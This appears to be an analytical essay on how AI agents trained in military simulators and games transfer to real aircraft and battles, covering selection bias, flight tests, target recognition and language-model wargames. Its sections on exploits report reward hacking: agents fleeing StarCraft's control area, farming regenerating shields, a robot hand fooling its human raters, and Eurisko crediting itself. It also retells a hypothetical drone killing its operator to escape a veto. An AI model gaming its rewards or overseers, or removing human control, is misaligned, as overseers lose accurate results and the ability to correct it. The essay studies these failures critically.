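where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The factor $m_K$ is about 2.51 for 100 policies and 3.24 for 1,000. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, the best of 100 scores about 12.5 points too high, and the best of 1,000 about 16. If every policy would win 60% of real battles, the chosen one would show a simulated win rate of about 72% or 76%, although choosing it gained nothing. The inflation grows slowly, to about 24 points for a million policies, but it never stops growing.

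Further testing removes only some of this. If $\varepsilon_i$ is luck, because the developer scored each policy on only a handful of battles, new battles will bring the score back to about $q$. But if $\varepsilon_i$ comes from an error in how the simulator models the policy's tactics, it will recur in every new battle in that simulator.

Policies usually differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score brings some real improvement. If their true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation $\tau$, then on average a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winner's lead is real. When $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 5 points, the best of 100 policies scores 17.7 points above average and is truly about 8.9 points better. When $\tau$ is only 1 point, it scores 12.8 points above average and is truly half a point better. The second case is probably more like the end of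 a training run, when the remaining candidates are all competent.

Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. Similar policies tend to share errors, so choosing the highest-scoring one inflates the score less. But a learning algorithm keeps changing its current policy in whatever direction raises the score, rather than drawing policies at random. Once a few attempts have scored higher because of an error, it moves towards policies that exploit it. A programming mistake can also raise a score by far more than 5 points.

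### Early experiments in military simulators

*Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early RAND experiment that trained agents to attack air defences in highly simplified missions in AFSIM, the US Air Force's simulation framework. The strike aircraft learned to cooperate with a jammer or decoy against a surface-to-air missile site. Real air forces do the same, so the tactic is sound in outline, but the details are less certain. How close an aircraft can safely fly in the simulation depends on how AFSIM models the jammer, and analysts have little to check that model against. Zhang and colleagues point out that air forces have flown very few real missions against air defences by the standards of machine learning, and that virtually all succeeded. The records therefore contain almost no examples of the failures an agent most needs to learn to avoid.

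The RAND team also found reinforcement learning inefficient and prone to collapse, in which an agent loses what it has learned. They warned that the choice of reward could drastically change an agent's behaviour in unexpected ways. They considered proximal policy optimisation (PPO) a step in the right direction because it limits how much a policy can change in one update, and many later teams adopted it. RAND's later report, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, attributes the interest in learned mission planning partly to the relative simplicity of the simulated environment. This simplicity makes learning practical, but it is achieved by omitting details of real missions.

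*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how the US Army Research Laboratory trained agents to command a simulated brigade. In the scenario, called TigerClaw, the Blue force must cross a wadi with few crossing points and defeat the Red force beyond it. The researchers first built it in StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game. They gave the game's units military symbols and took weapon ranges from open sources, but they estimated damage and toughness, aiming for a fight that would challenge both sides. The agent gained 10 points for crossing the wadi and for each Red unit destroyed, and lost 10 for retreating and for each Blue unit lost. In 100 test battles it scored slightly better than a human player did in 10, with fewer Blue casualties. This result shows that the agent learned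 the game, but it shows little about how the agent would command a real brigade, because the designers had balanced the fight themselves.

The team then moved TigerClaw to OpSim, a military planning simulator, and trained an agent on 212,000 battles in 44 hours. Compared with a commander that followed rules written by military experts, the agent cut average Blue casualties from about 4 to 0.4 and raised Red casualties from 5.4 to 8.4. It did this by fighting only with its tank and infantry fighting vehicle companies and keeping vulnerable units out of contact. The tactic is plausible, but it would also look good if OpSim underrated what the other units contribute to a battle, and casualty figures can't separate these explanations. The researchers tested the version of the policy that had earned the highest average reward in training, so the selection effect applies. Testing it in 100 new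 battles should have removed the part of that effect due to luck, but not any part due to errors in OpSim, because the new battles also took place there.

Goecks and colleagues also describe an experiment by Boron and Darken in which agents attacked a static defender on a grid and Lanchester's equations determined the losses. Changing the discount factor changed which principles of war, such as massing forces, the agents appeared to follow. An officer watching a replay might think such an agent understood doctrine when its behavior resulted from that one training setting.

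The Livermore team used a 20-by-20 grid in Abmarl, its own software, to choose the training set-up for its JCATS maze. An agent that could see its surroundings learned the route in one minute, after 132,000 steps, but JCATS could not easily supply that view. An agent that knew only its own position needed 2.5 million steps if it lost points for walking into barriers, and 300,000 if it did not. The team used a position-only set-up in JCATS, where the unit learned the maze from scratch and began heading the right way after an hour.

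An agent that observes only its position has learned a single map, so it would walk into a fence that someone had moved. But it is unusually easy to inspect because it is so simple. The team drew an arrow at each point of the map to show the agent's move there, so a reader can see the whole policy at once, including any arrow that points through a wall. Nobody could draw such a diagram for the Army's StarCraft agent, because it received 20 image layers at every step.

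The British agent for the Red side won 91% of its campaigns in RET, which Chance and colleagues compare with 27% for a human user's plan in the same scenario. The agent had practised against this Blue force thousands of times, so the gap reflects practice as much as any better judgement. The 91% comes from 200 test campaigns, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. In Command, the more detailed simulator, the agent successfully defended a stretch of coast against Blue's fixed plan in 85% of campaigns.

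In Command, the team rewarded the agent for curiosity as well as success. A neural network predicted the next situation, and the agent received a larger reward when the prediction was wrong. The combined reward outperformed the success reward alone by 18% and the curiosity reward alone by 14%. Curiosity draws an agent towards unfamiliar parts of a simulator, which may also be the parts its builders tested least. The team anticipated some of this and penalised units that strayed too far from the battle. It also gave no reward for a step in which a unit tried something impossible, such as sailing a ship onto land.

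Replays and heat maps from RET showed how Red won. Its fighters protected a satellite ground station, so it kept receiving information about Blue's positions. Its aircraft for attacking air defences waited at the edge of Blue's missile range until all of them could strike together. Both are recognisable tactics, but the waiting depends heavily on RET's simplified rules, under which a weapon's range limit is a sphere and aircraft use no fuel. A real pilot would have to guess where the edge was and couldn't circle there indefinitely. Chance and colleagues add that a real Red commander might refuse some of the risks the agent took, though they reasonably advise Blue to prepare for one who would take them.

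### Air-combat agents in 2025 and 2026

Brazilian researchers have since trained agents for air combat beyond visual range. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes fights between two pairs of simulated F-16s that start 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. The learned policy controls only the engagement. Hand-written rules handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base, which keeps the system easier to inspect.

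The team compared four algorithms, training each five times with different random seeds and reporting the average and the spread. This is a sensible protection against the selection effect, since a single lucky run can't be reported as the main result. PPO earned the highest reward. A2C, which the Army team had used in OpSim, made little progress with its default settings.

The reward increases when Blue aircraft point at Red aircraft that are pointing away, and it includes a bonus for speed. Dantas and colleagues first rewarded each aircraft separately, but the agents pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered. When the reward was for the whole team, the agents began to support each other. Brazilian Air Force pilots watched recordings and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training.

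The researchers interpret high rewards in short fights as decisive engagements. But the reward contains no term for shooting down an aircraft, and a fight also ends when one of the hand-written rules takes control of an aircraft, so neither the reward nor the length of a fight shows who won. The researchers also acknowledge that all the fighting takes place at one altitude, that the opponents do not adapt, and that nobody has compared the behaviour with real flight data.

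Sometimes an agent fails to learn the task. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), agents had to fly a simulated F-16 through a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide. Reinforcement learning occasionally succeeded when the agent had a few distance sensors, but never when it had many. An agent that imitated an autopilot got through reliably, as did a conventional controller whose published equations contain only four constants. Search, an Air Force test pilot, recommends the simplest method that does the job reliably. A simple controller also limits the selection effect, because four constants can fit a simulator's errors in far fewer ways than a neural network can.

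### Exploits and how researchers noticed them

The clearest military case of simulator exploitation comes from the Army work, where Goecks and colleagues found in early experiments that an agent had learned to drive armoured vehicles across impassable terrain because of a flaw in the simulator. They do not identify the simulator or say how many points the shortcut was worth, but a flaw of this kind could decide the battle in a scenario built around an impassable wadi. They warn that such behaviour often goes unnoticed until someone carefully examines what the trained agent does.

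*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprises from researchers in several branches of machine learning, many of them first-hand. Two come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft in which a separate agent controls each unit. In one, the rewards were rising and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought quite competently. The agents' side really was winning more, so another thousand test battles would have confirmed the improvement without revealing that it came from the built-in AI. The researchers stopped this by changing what happened at the boundary.

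In the other case, agents earned points for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies' shields recover over time, so the agents held back from killing them, waited for the shields to return and shot at them again. The mistake was in the reward, since shields do regenerate in StarCraft and the simulator reproduced this correctly. The distinction matters when repairing a military simulator, because greater fidelity would not fix the shield problem and might create more like it. Whether a fault is classed as a simulator problem or a reward problem is also partly a matter of choice. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classed the runaway units as a reward problem if the researchers had penalised leaving the area instead of changing the boundary.

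Fixing one error in a simulator may not stop agents from exploiting others. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders first won by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever, since the playing field had no edge. After the researchers added boundaries, the hiders later learned to force a ramp out through the wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, so the seekers could not use it. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the physics let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

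Simulators that are neural networks have the same weakness. Ha and Schmidhuber trained one on the video game *Doom* and then trained an agent inside it to avoid monsters' fireballs. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing or made a fireball disappear as it formed, which doesn't work in the real game. The agent had moved into situations unlike those in the network's training data, where the network's predictions were wrong.

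Goecks and colleagues think an agent that looks for loopholes can help developers find and repair them. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) supports this by comparing two agents in a game where a wall was missing its collision data. A scripted agent followed the game's navigation map around the wall and never found the flaw, while a learning agent soon walked through the wall. This is a good reason to test a simulator with learning agents before anyone relies on it, though an agent will only find errors that raise its score, not ones that make a good tactic look bad.

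### Eurisko's fleets

Computer programs had surprised wargamers long before these experiments. In 1981 Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, won a national wargame championship in California. Lenat (1983) describes the task as designing naval fleets, but the ships were spaceships in a game called Traveller, and each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on them. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), most players built about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun.

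Lenat gave Eurisko descriptions of 146 concepts from the game. Over several weeks it designed fleets, fought about 10,000 simulated battles and adjusted its designs after each one. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first tournament battle, the opponent destroyed 50 of them but lost 19 of its 20 ships. Eurisko also had a tiny unarmed vessel that was almost impossible to hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat kept surviving after the rest of its fleet was gone.

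These tactics worked in the Traveller tournament because it used the same rules that Eurisko had practised with. They would be poor advice for a real navy, because they depended on the game's prices for imaginary ships. The tournament also decided each battle separately, so slow ships never fell behind during a long campaign. The organisers changed the rules significantly for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week in advance, but Eurisko won again, so at least some of what it had learned did not depend on the original loopholes. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournament if Eurisko entered and won a third time.

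Eurisko had a lot of help. Lenat checked its results each morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. A sceptic in *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that even this overstates the program's share, because Lenat was promoting it. A human player may also have come up with a similar fleet. *Hobby Pages* (2025), a hobbyist's blog and a weak source on this point, reports that the 1981 runner-up also had many small, heavily armoured ships.

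Eurisko also exploited its own scoring system. It gave each concept a number for its worth and recorded which rule had created it. Lenat noticed that one new rule's worth kept rising. Johnson reports that the rule looked for the most valuable concepts and entered its own name as their creator, but did nothing useful.

### Telling a tactic from an artefact

*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) is optimistic about such surprises. It argues that most senior officers have had the same training and careers and probably think alike, so an agent without that background could offer useful new ideas. Eurisko's victory gives this some support. But such an agent also lacks any knowledge that the simulator leaves out. An officer who rejects its strange plan may be prejudiced, or may know about an obstacle missing from the simulator, such as a ravine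 that tanks can't cross.

One way to find out is to change the rule that a tactic seems to depend on. For the Red aircraft waiting outside missile range, analysts could vary the range from one campaign to the next, make the aircraft burn fuel while they wait, and repeat the 200 tests. If Red still won about 91% of the time, the tactic would not depend on RET's sharp boundary or on waiting without burning fuel. If the win rate collapsed, the analysts would at least know which facts about real missiles and aircraft they had to establish. They should try several values, since one small change in a chaotic combat model can reverse a result for no tactical reason.

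Replays exposed the StarCraft runaways because the behaviour looked absurd, but they are less useful when an artefact looks normal. The Brazilian pilots' approval is good evidence that the agents did nothing ridiculous, but a familiar manoeuvre can still succeed only because the simulated missile is too easy to dodge. Experts are also bad at recognising real innovations. For example, most Traveller players would probably have rejected Eurisko's fleet on sight.

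Human approval is even less reliable when it is part of the reward. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which came closer to grasping an object. The hand, trained on these judgments, learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. For a combat agent, the equivalent precaution would be to use reviewers whose opinions played no part in its training.

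### The drone that did not kill its operator

The most widely repeated example of a military agent exploiting its simulator never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator when the operator refused permission to attack. Once trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

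The Air Force said that it had conducted no such simulation, according to an update to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The story is therefore no evidence about how any drone or agent behaves, but it has some value as an illustration because it describes a reward with the same kind of fault as the StarCraft shield reward. An agent could learn this behaviour only if the simulator's designer had included the operator and the tower as things the drone could attack, and had let the loss of either one remove the veto. No test in a simulator without those details could rule the behaviour out.

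### Human opponents as a test

Most of the agents described here faced scripted or otherwise fixed opponents, which don't look for weaknesses. If an agent has a weakness that such an opponent exposes in one battle out of 1,000, a test of 200 battles has an 82% chance of missing it. A human who discovers the same weakness can use it in every later battle and tell other players about it.

The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament could provide this kind of test, though the organisers have not yet published results. Strategy Robot's agent is harder to beat than a scripted opponent, since the Marine Corps describes it as using game theory to generate plans and adapt them during play. Harper reports that active and reserve troops, government civilians and defence contractors could apply, and that the best performers will win prizes. A language model will help players review their games and find their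 strengths and weaknesses. The prizes should encourage players to look for tricks that beat the agent, which is useful if the organisers record the tricks as well as the scores.

The win rate alone would be hard to interpret. A player who beats the agent once may have been lucky, and with many entrants luck will inflate the best record, just as it inflates the best policy's score. It would be more informative to know whether other players could repeat a winning trick, and whether the agent stayed the same throughout or learned from its defeats.

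Human opponents also play inside the simulator. If Command makes a missile too accurate, both sides can benefit, and a skilled player may exploit the error just as the agent does. The tournament can therefore reveal situations in which the agent plays Command badly, but it can't show that good play in Command would win a real battle. To help judge this, the organisers could ask officers with experience of the real weapons, after each game, which of the winning moves they would refuse to try at sea.

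## Flight tests and field trials of systems trained in simulation

Officers can say which of an agent's moves they would refuse to try, but measuring the sim-to-real gap requires a test with real equipment. Dantas and colleagues point out that more of what an agent learns transfers to the real world when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. A flight test usually replaces only some of these simulated components with real ones, so it rarely measures the whole gap.

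Take an agent that has to dodge missiles. Let $J(A,M)$ be its score in the real aircraft $A$ against the real missile $M$, and let hats mark the simulated versions. The gap then splits in two:

$$J(\hat A,\hat M)-J(A,M)=\left[J(\hat A,\hat M)-J(A,\hat M)\right]+\left[J(A,\hat M)-J(A,M)\right]$$

A test pilot can measure how an agent's escape rate changes between full simulation and the real jet by flying the jet against a simulated missile. Measuring how the rate changes between a simulated missile and a real one requires a real missile, or very good data on one. Suppose the agent escapes 80% of the time in full simulation and 78% of the time in the real jet against the simulated missile, but would escape a real missile only 40% of the time. The flights would reveal the loss of two percentage points but not the further loss of 38.

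### Domain randomisation

Developers often use domain randomisation to narrow the gap before the first flight. For each training run, the simulator draws a new set of settings $\xi$ from a distribution $D$ that the developer has chosen, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the best average score:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim D}\left[J_{\hat P_{\xi}}(\pi)\right]$$

Suppose a jet can defeat a missile by starting a hard turn between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds before impact, and every missile in the simulator closes at 800 metres per second. An agent can then escape every time by turning when the missile is 1,600 metres away. A real missile closing at 1,100 metres per second covers that distance in less than 1.5 seconds, so the agent would turn too late.

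If the simulator instead draws the closing speed from between 500 and 1,200 metres per second, with every value equally likely, no single turning distance works for all speeds. The best one, 1,800 metres, works in about 69% of runs. An agent that observes the closing speed can succeed every time by dividing the distance by the speed and turning two seconds before impact. It did not need to learn this rule when it trained at only one speed.

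A developer would vary the missile's speed because intelligence about foreign missiles is uncertain. The developer could also vary the delay in the controls, the error in the missile's measured position, and the jet's weight, which falls as the engine burns fuel. But training on wide ranges can reduce performance. In this example, an agent that can't observe the closing speed can escape at most 69% of the time, although it would escape every time if the developer knew the true speed and trained it on that alone.

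Randomisation varies only what the simulator models, so it couldn't help with the merged Red columns. A second missile would cause a similar problem. If the enemy fires one shortly after the first, the jet needs enough speed left for another hard turn. An agent trained in a simulator that only ever launches one missile won't learn to save that speed, however much the simulator varies speed, weight and delay.

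### AlphaDogfight and its perfect information

The American series of air-combat tests began with a contest held entirely in simulation. DARPA wanted to know whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, as DeMay, White and colleagues explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). Eight teams entered. On 20 August 2020 the winning agent, from the small defence contractor Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0, according to the host, Johns Hopkins APL.

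The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that the simulator gave the agents the opponent's position, velocity, orientation, rate of rotation and remaining health, all without sensor noise, and let them act 50 times per simulated second. A pilot in a real dogfight has to keep the other jet in sight, often over one shoulder under high g-forces, and has no readout of its health.

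The gun was also generous. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of the agent's nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

$$\frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

so a jet at 500 feet did damage five times as fast as one at 2,500 feet. The formula has no bullets that take time to arrive or run out. Pope and colleagues report that their agent took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side, which suits this rule well. The agent that beat Banger had also not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). Some of its advantage may therefore have come from risks that a trained pilot avoids by habit, and the 5–0 score doesn't show how much.

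Pope and colleagues trained their agent partly from the contest's own starting positions, and in later versions they added random noise to those positions to prevent overfitting. Later versions scored better, but the team also changed other parts of the agent, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the noise. The simulated physics stayed fixed, and the agent always had perfect information. The team left domain randomisation and imperfect information to future work.

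In *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021), DARPA's programme manager, listed as "not debatable" the claim that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. This may be right, but a simulated gunfight with perfect information is weak evidence for it.

### The X-62A dogfights

Javorsek's slides planned a gradual move from simulation to small drones, then a jet trainer, then an F-16. DARPA skipped the small aircraft and went straight to the X-62A, the current designation of VISTA, which saved a year or more according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Since then, the tests have replaced different parts of the simulation with real ones:

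| Test | Agent's aircraft | Opponent or target | Source of its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Simulated | Simulated F-16 | Simulator |
| First X-62A flights, December 2022 | Real | Simulated | Simulator |
| Dogfights, September 2023 | Real | Real F-16 | Data from the other jet |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Real | Simulated missile | Simulator |
| Have Heat, April 2026 | Real | Real T-38 | Infrared sensor |

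Four organisations flew AI agents in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then ran the DARPA programme, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not say how large the differences were.

The amount of reworking gives a rough idea of the sim-to-real gap. The X-62A team flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of software that the jet needs to fly safely, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the jet flies. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. The number of changed lines is a poor measure of the gap, since many of the changes may have added features or safety checks. But agents that transferred cleanly from simulation to the jet would presumably not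 have needed reprogramming so often.

Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, describes one of the corrections in *Autonomy for the World*. The company says that pilots on early flights found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to the distance to the target, and engineers built it into the training. Shield AI doesn't explain why the agent was so aggressive, but a damage formula like AlphaDogfight's would encourage this behavior, because damage rises as the distance shrinks and an overshoot risks only a simulated jet.

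The team also had to add rules that the contest lacked. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists limits on the flight envelope, avoidance of the ground and other aircraft, combat training rules and clear avenues of fire. In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, starting from defensive positions and working up to nose-to-nose passes. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over one second from a collision. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, and TWZ reports no violations of the training rules.

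This is strong evidence that an agent trained in simulation can fly a fighter safely near another aircraft. It is much less clear whether the agent can win, because the Pentagon has not said who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't say whether that test took place in the air.

Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told TWZ that its fighter agent wins 99.9% of engagements. Testers would need about 3,000 fights without a defeat to show with 95% confidence that an agent wins at least that often. The 21 flights can't have included that many fights, so the figure almost certainly comes from simulation.

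The X-62A also makes the transfer easier than an ordinary jet would. A Lockheed Martin engineer told DARPA that its flight controls accept an agent's commands as if the agent were still controlling the simulated model of the aircraft. Search notes that the agent received the data it needed from the adversary instead of from sensors. Fewer than 100 numbers might describe the adversary's state, whereas real sensors could send megabits per second for the aircraft's computer to interpret. The September dogfights therefore used a real jet and a human opponent but kept AlphaDogfight's most convenient assumption, that the agent always knows where the enemy is.

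A newer programme, VENOM, does without some of the special equipment. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the programme manager, said that many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

### Have Remy

The most detailed public account of an attempt to fly a real jet with agents trained in simulation comes from Have Remy, a project of the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works. The project aimed to find out whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations could evade missiles in a real aircraft.

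Lockheed Martin first developed dozens of agents, according to Aerospace America. The company's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that training took hours and covered billions of simulated missions. The highest-scoring agents moved from a low-fidelity simulator to a medium-fidelity one and then a high-fidelity one. At the last stage, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres they expected to fly.

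First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the simulation settings were randomised in the hope that real-world dynamics would fall within the range covered in training. Wang didn't list the settings. Testing the agents in three simulators of increasing fidelity should have removed those that relied on errors found only in the simplest one, but not those that relied on errors common to all three.

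At least five agents flew the X-62A in about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then controlled the jet until it dodged a missile, was hit by it, or exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points.

Mostly the agents did what the pilots expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot, said they sometimes did things a pilot would not recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile. Wang described one flight as "extremely nauseating". A pilot normally turns left by banking left and pulling, but the agent banked right and pushed. This also took the jet left, but it lifted the crew out of their seats and the turn ended in a dive.

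The agent's negative-g manoeuvre may be useful. Pilots dislike negative g partly because the human body tolerates it badly, and an uncrewed jet would not have that problem. The manoeuvre may instead have been simulator exploitation, if the simulated missile was unrealistically bad at following that kind of turn. The flight over California showed that a real F-16 can perform the manoeuvre, but it couldn't show which explanation is right because the missile in that test was also simulated.

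The same limit applies to all of Have Remy, whose flights tested the aircraft model (the first bracket in the equation above) but not the threat model. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* reports that the onboard AI detected the missile, but the warning was simulated, so the flights didn't test detection either. OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, said the aircraft had responded appropriately "to keep the pilot alive". Nobody can know that the response was appropriate without evidence about how a real missile would have reacted.

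The participants told Aerospace America that the project was about whether the training method could carry over from simulation to flight, and all of them agreed that it had. They said the aim was not for the AI to dodge every missile, since some scenarios made escape impossible. Neither Aerospace America nor Lockheed Martin gives an escape rate, and one would have been imprecise anyway. If five agents shared 100 test points equally, each had 20, and an escape rate of 80% measured over 20 trials has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

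Comparing the same manoeuvre in the simulator and in the air would be more informative, and the project had the tools to do so. Lockheed Martin says that students gave feedback on monitoring algorithms that track how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its simulated performance. Engineers could also recreate the observed behaviour in simulation, fix problems and send an updated agent to the jet within hours. This is probably the most valuable part of Have Remy, since it lets developers find and correct errors in the aircraft model. But once they have adjusted a simulator or an agent to match a set of flights, agreement with those flights is no longer independent evidence, so they need new flights to check the result.

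### A live target and a real sensor

On 4 August 2026, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force announced tests that did not rely on the most convenient assumption of earlier ones. In the Have Heat programme, the X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that searches for aircraft by their heat, and an AI agent used its data to intercept a live T-38 jet trainer. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) confirms that the flights took place in April. *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (Lockheed Martin, 2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

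Real sensors fail in ways that an agent given exact simulated positions never encounters. *Search* notes that infrared cameras can lose a target when it stands out too little against the sky. An agent that completes an intercept on live infrared data has coped with at least some of its noise and gaps. Neither the 2023 dogfights nor Have Remy could show that an agent can do this.

The figures come from Lockheed Martin, which supplied both the agent and the sensor. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler's article for the Air Force, confirms that an agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target but doesn't repeat the figures. Lockheed Martin doesn't say how many intercepts the agent attempted. If it succeeded in 27 out of 27, we could be 95% confident that its true success rate under those conditions was at least about 89%. If it took 40 attempts to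 make 27 intercepts, its measured rate was 68%.

The announcement also leaves out whether the T-38 tried to get away. An intercept means reaching a good tactical position, which is easier than a fight, and a trainer flying a predictable course would be an easy target. The tests are therefore better evidence of how well the agent uses a real sensor than of how well it would handle an enemy who hides or turns hard. Kohler reports that the next upgrade will add a radar, which would give the agent a second source of data on the target.

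### When a system is confidently wrong

The test flights had crews and safety limits to guard against errors when an agent met something unfamiliar. With a target-recognition system, the only warning may be the system's own confidence score. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test in which that score was badly wrong. Defense One first reported this in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) covered the report that December.

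The experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view, then several missiles in data from a different sensor that pointed almost straight down. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%. A user who trusted that confidence would expect 10 errors in 100 identifications and get about 75. A rule that sent only low-confidence identifications to a human analyst would have missed most of the errors.

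Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which change caused the failure. Simpson gave no sample size, and the report doesn't say that the training data were simulated. The case is therefore weak evidence about simulators. But it shows that a system can fail outside its training conditions without any drop in confidence, and an agent trained in a simulator could fail the same way outside it.

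Synthetic images are one possible remedy for gaps in real imagery. Armed forces may have many overhead pictures of a foreign missile launcher but very few from the side, and a computer can generate the missing views. This is a form of domain randomisation, since the developer can vary the angle, lighting and distance. Like other forms, it covers only what developers model, so if nobody models a camouflage net, none of the images will show the launcher under one.

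### Camouflage in Ukraine

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in early 2026 that automatic targeting on the Ukrainian front captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged", according to Air Force Times. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets that are not hidden. Aero Center leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

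Matviyuk didn't say whether the company trains its drones on synthetic data, so we can't use the figure to measure how much performance such drones lose between simulation and battle. To measure that, a developer would have to report a drone's success rate on synthetic test images and its rate against real targets, preferably counting camouflaged and exposed targets separately. Matviyuk's estimate is only a rough version of the rate against real targets.

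The same article cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, on Maven, the American military's AI targeting platform. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures don't isolate the effect of synthetic data either, but they suggest that developers should include bad weather as well as camouflage when they train target recognition in a simulator, and test the system against real examples of both.

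## Wargame experiments with language models

Developers can test an air-combat agent in a real jet, but they cannot test an AI adviser in a real nuclear crisis. Researchers instead use wargames played by large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of text and respond in text. The simulator in these games is mostly text too. The model receives a briefing, rather than the twelve numbers the missile-evasion agent received at each step, and draws on whatever its training text contained about war.

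### How the games work

The organisers write a scenario describing the countries, their forces and the dispute between them. Each turn, a model playing one country reads the scenario and a record of earlier turns. It picks from a list of permitted moves or writes its own orders. A person, a computer program or a second language model determines what the moves achieve.

Each step in designing a wargame for language models leaves something out. The scenario fixes what each country stands to lose before play begins. One model usually plays a whole government, so the game omits events such as a minister resigning or a general misreading an order. Giving the model a list of moves makes results easy to count, but it excludes any option the designer didn't think of and fixes how many of the options are violent.

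Wargame designers have long had to choose between fixed rules and a referee's judgment. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, recounts that the Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel met resistance because its rules were so burdensome, and that later officers let the game's directors judge results from experience instead. A program used as referee works like the Prussian rule book, applying the same formula however odd the situation. A second language model is more like the experienced director, but it learned from text, as the players did, so it may share their mistaken ideas about what works in war.

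### Early comparisons

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put commercially available language models in charge of eight simulated nations and scored how far their actions escalated over time. Several models tended to escalate, and arms races developed. The experiment had no human players for comparison, so it couldn't show whether officials would have escalated less.

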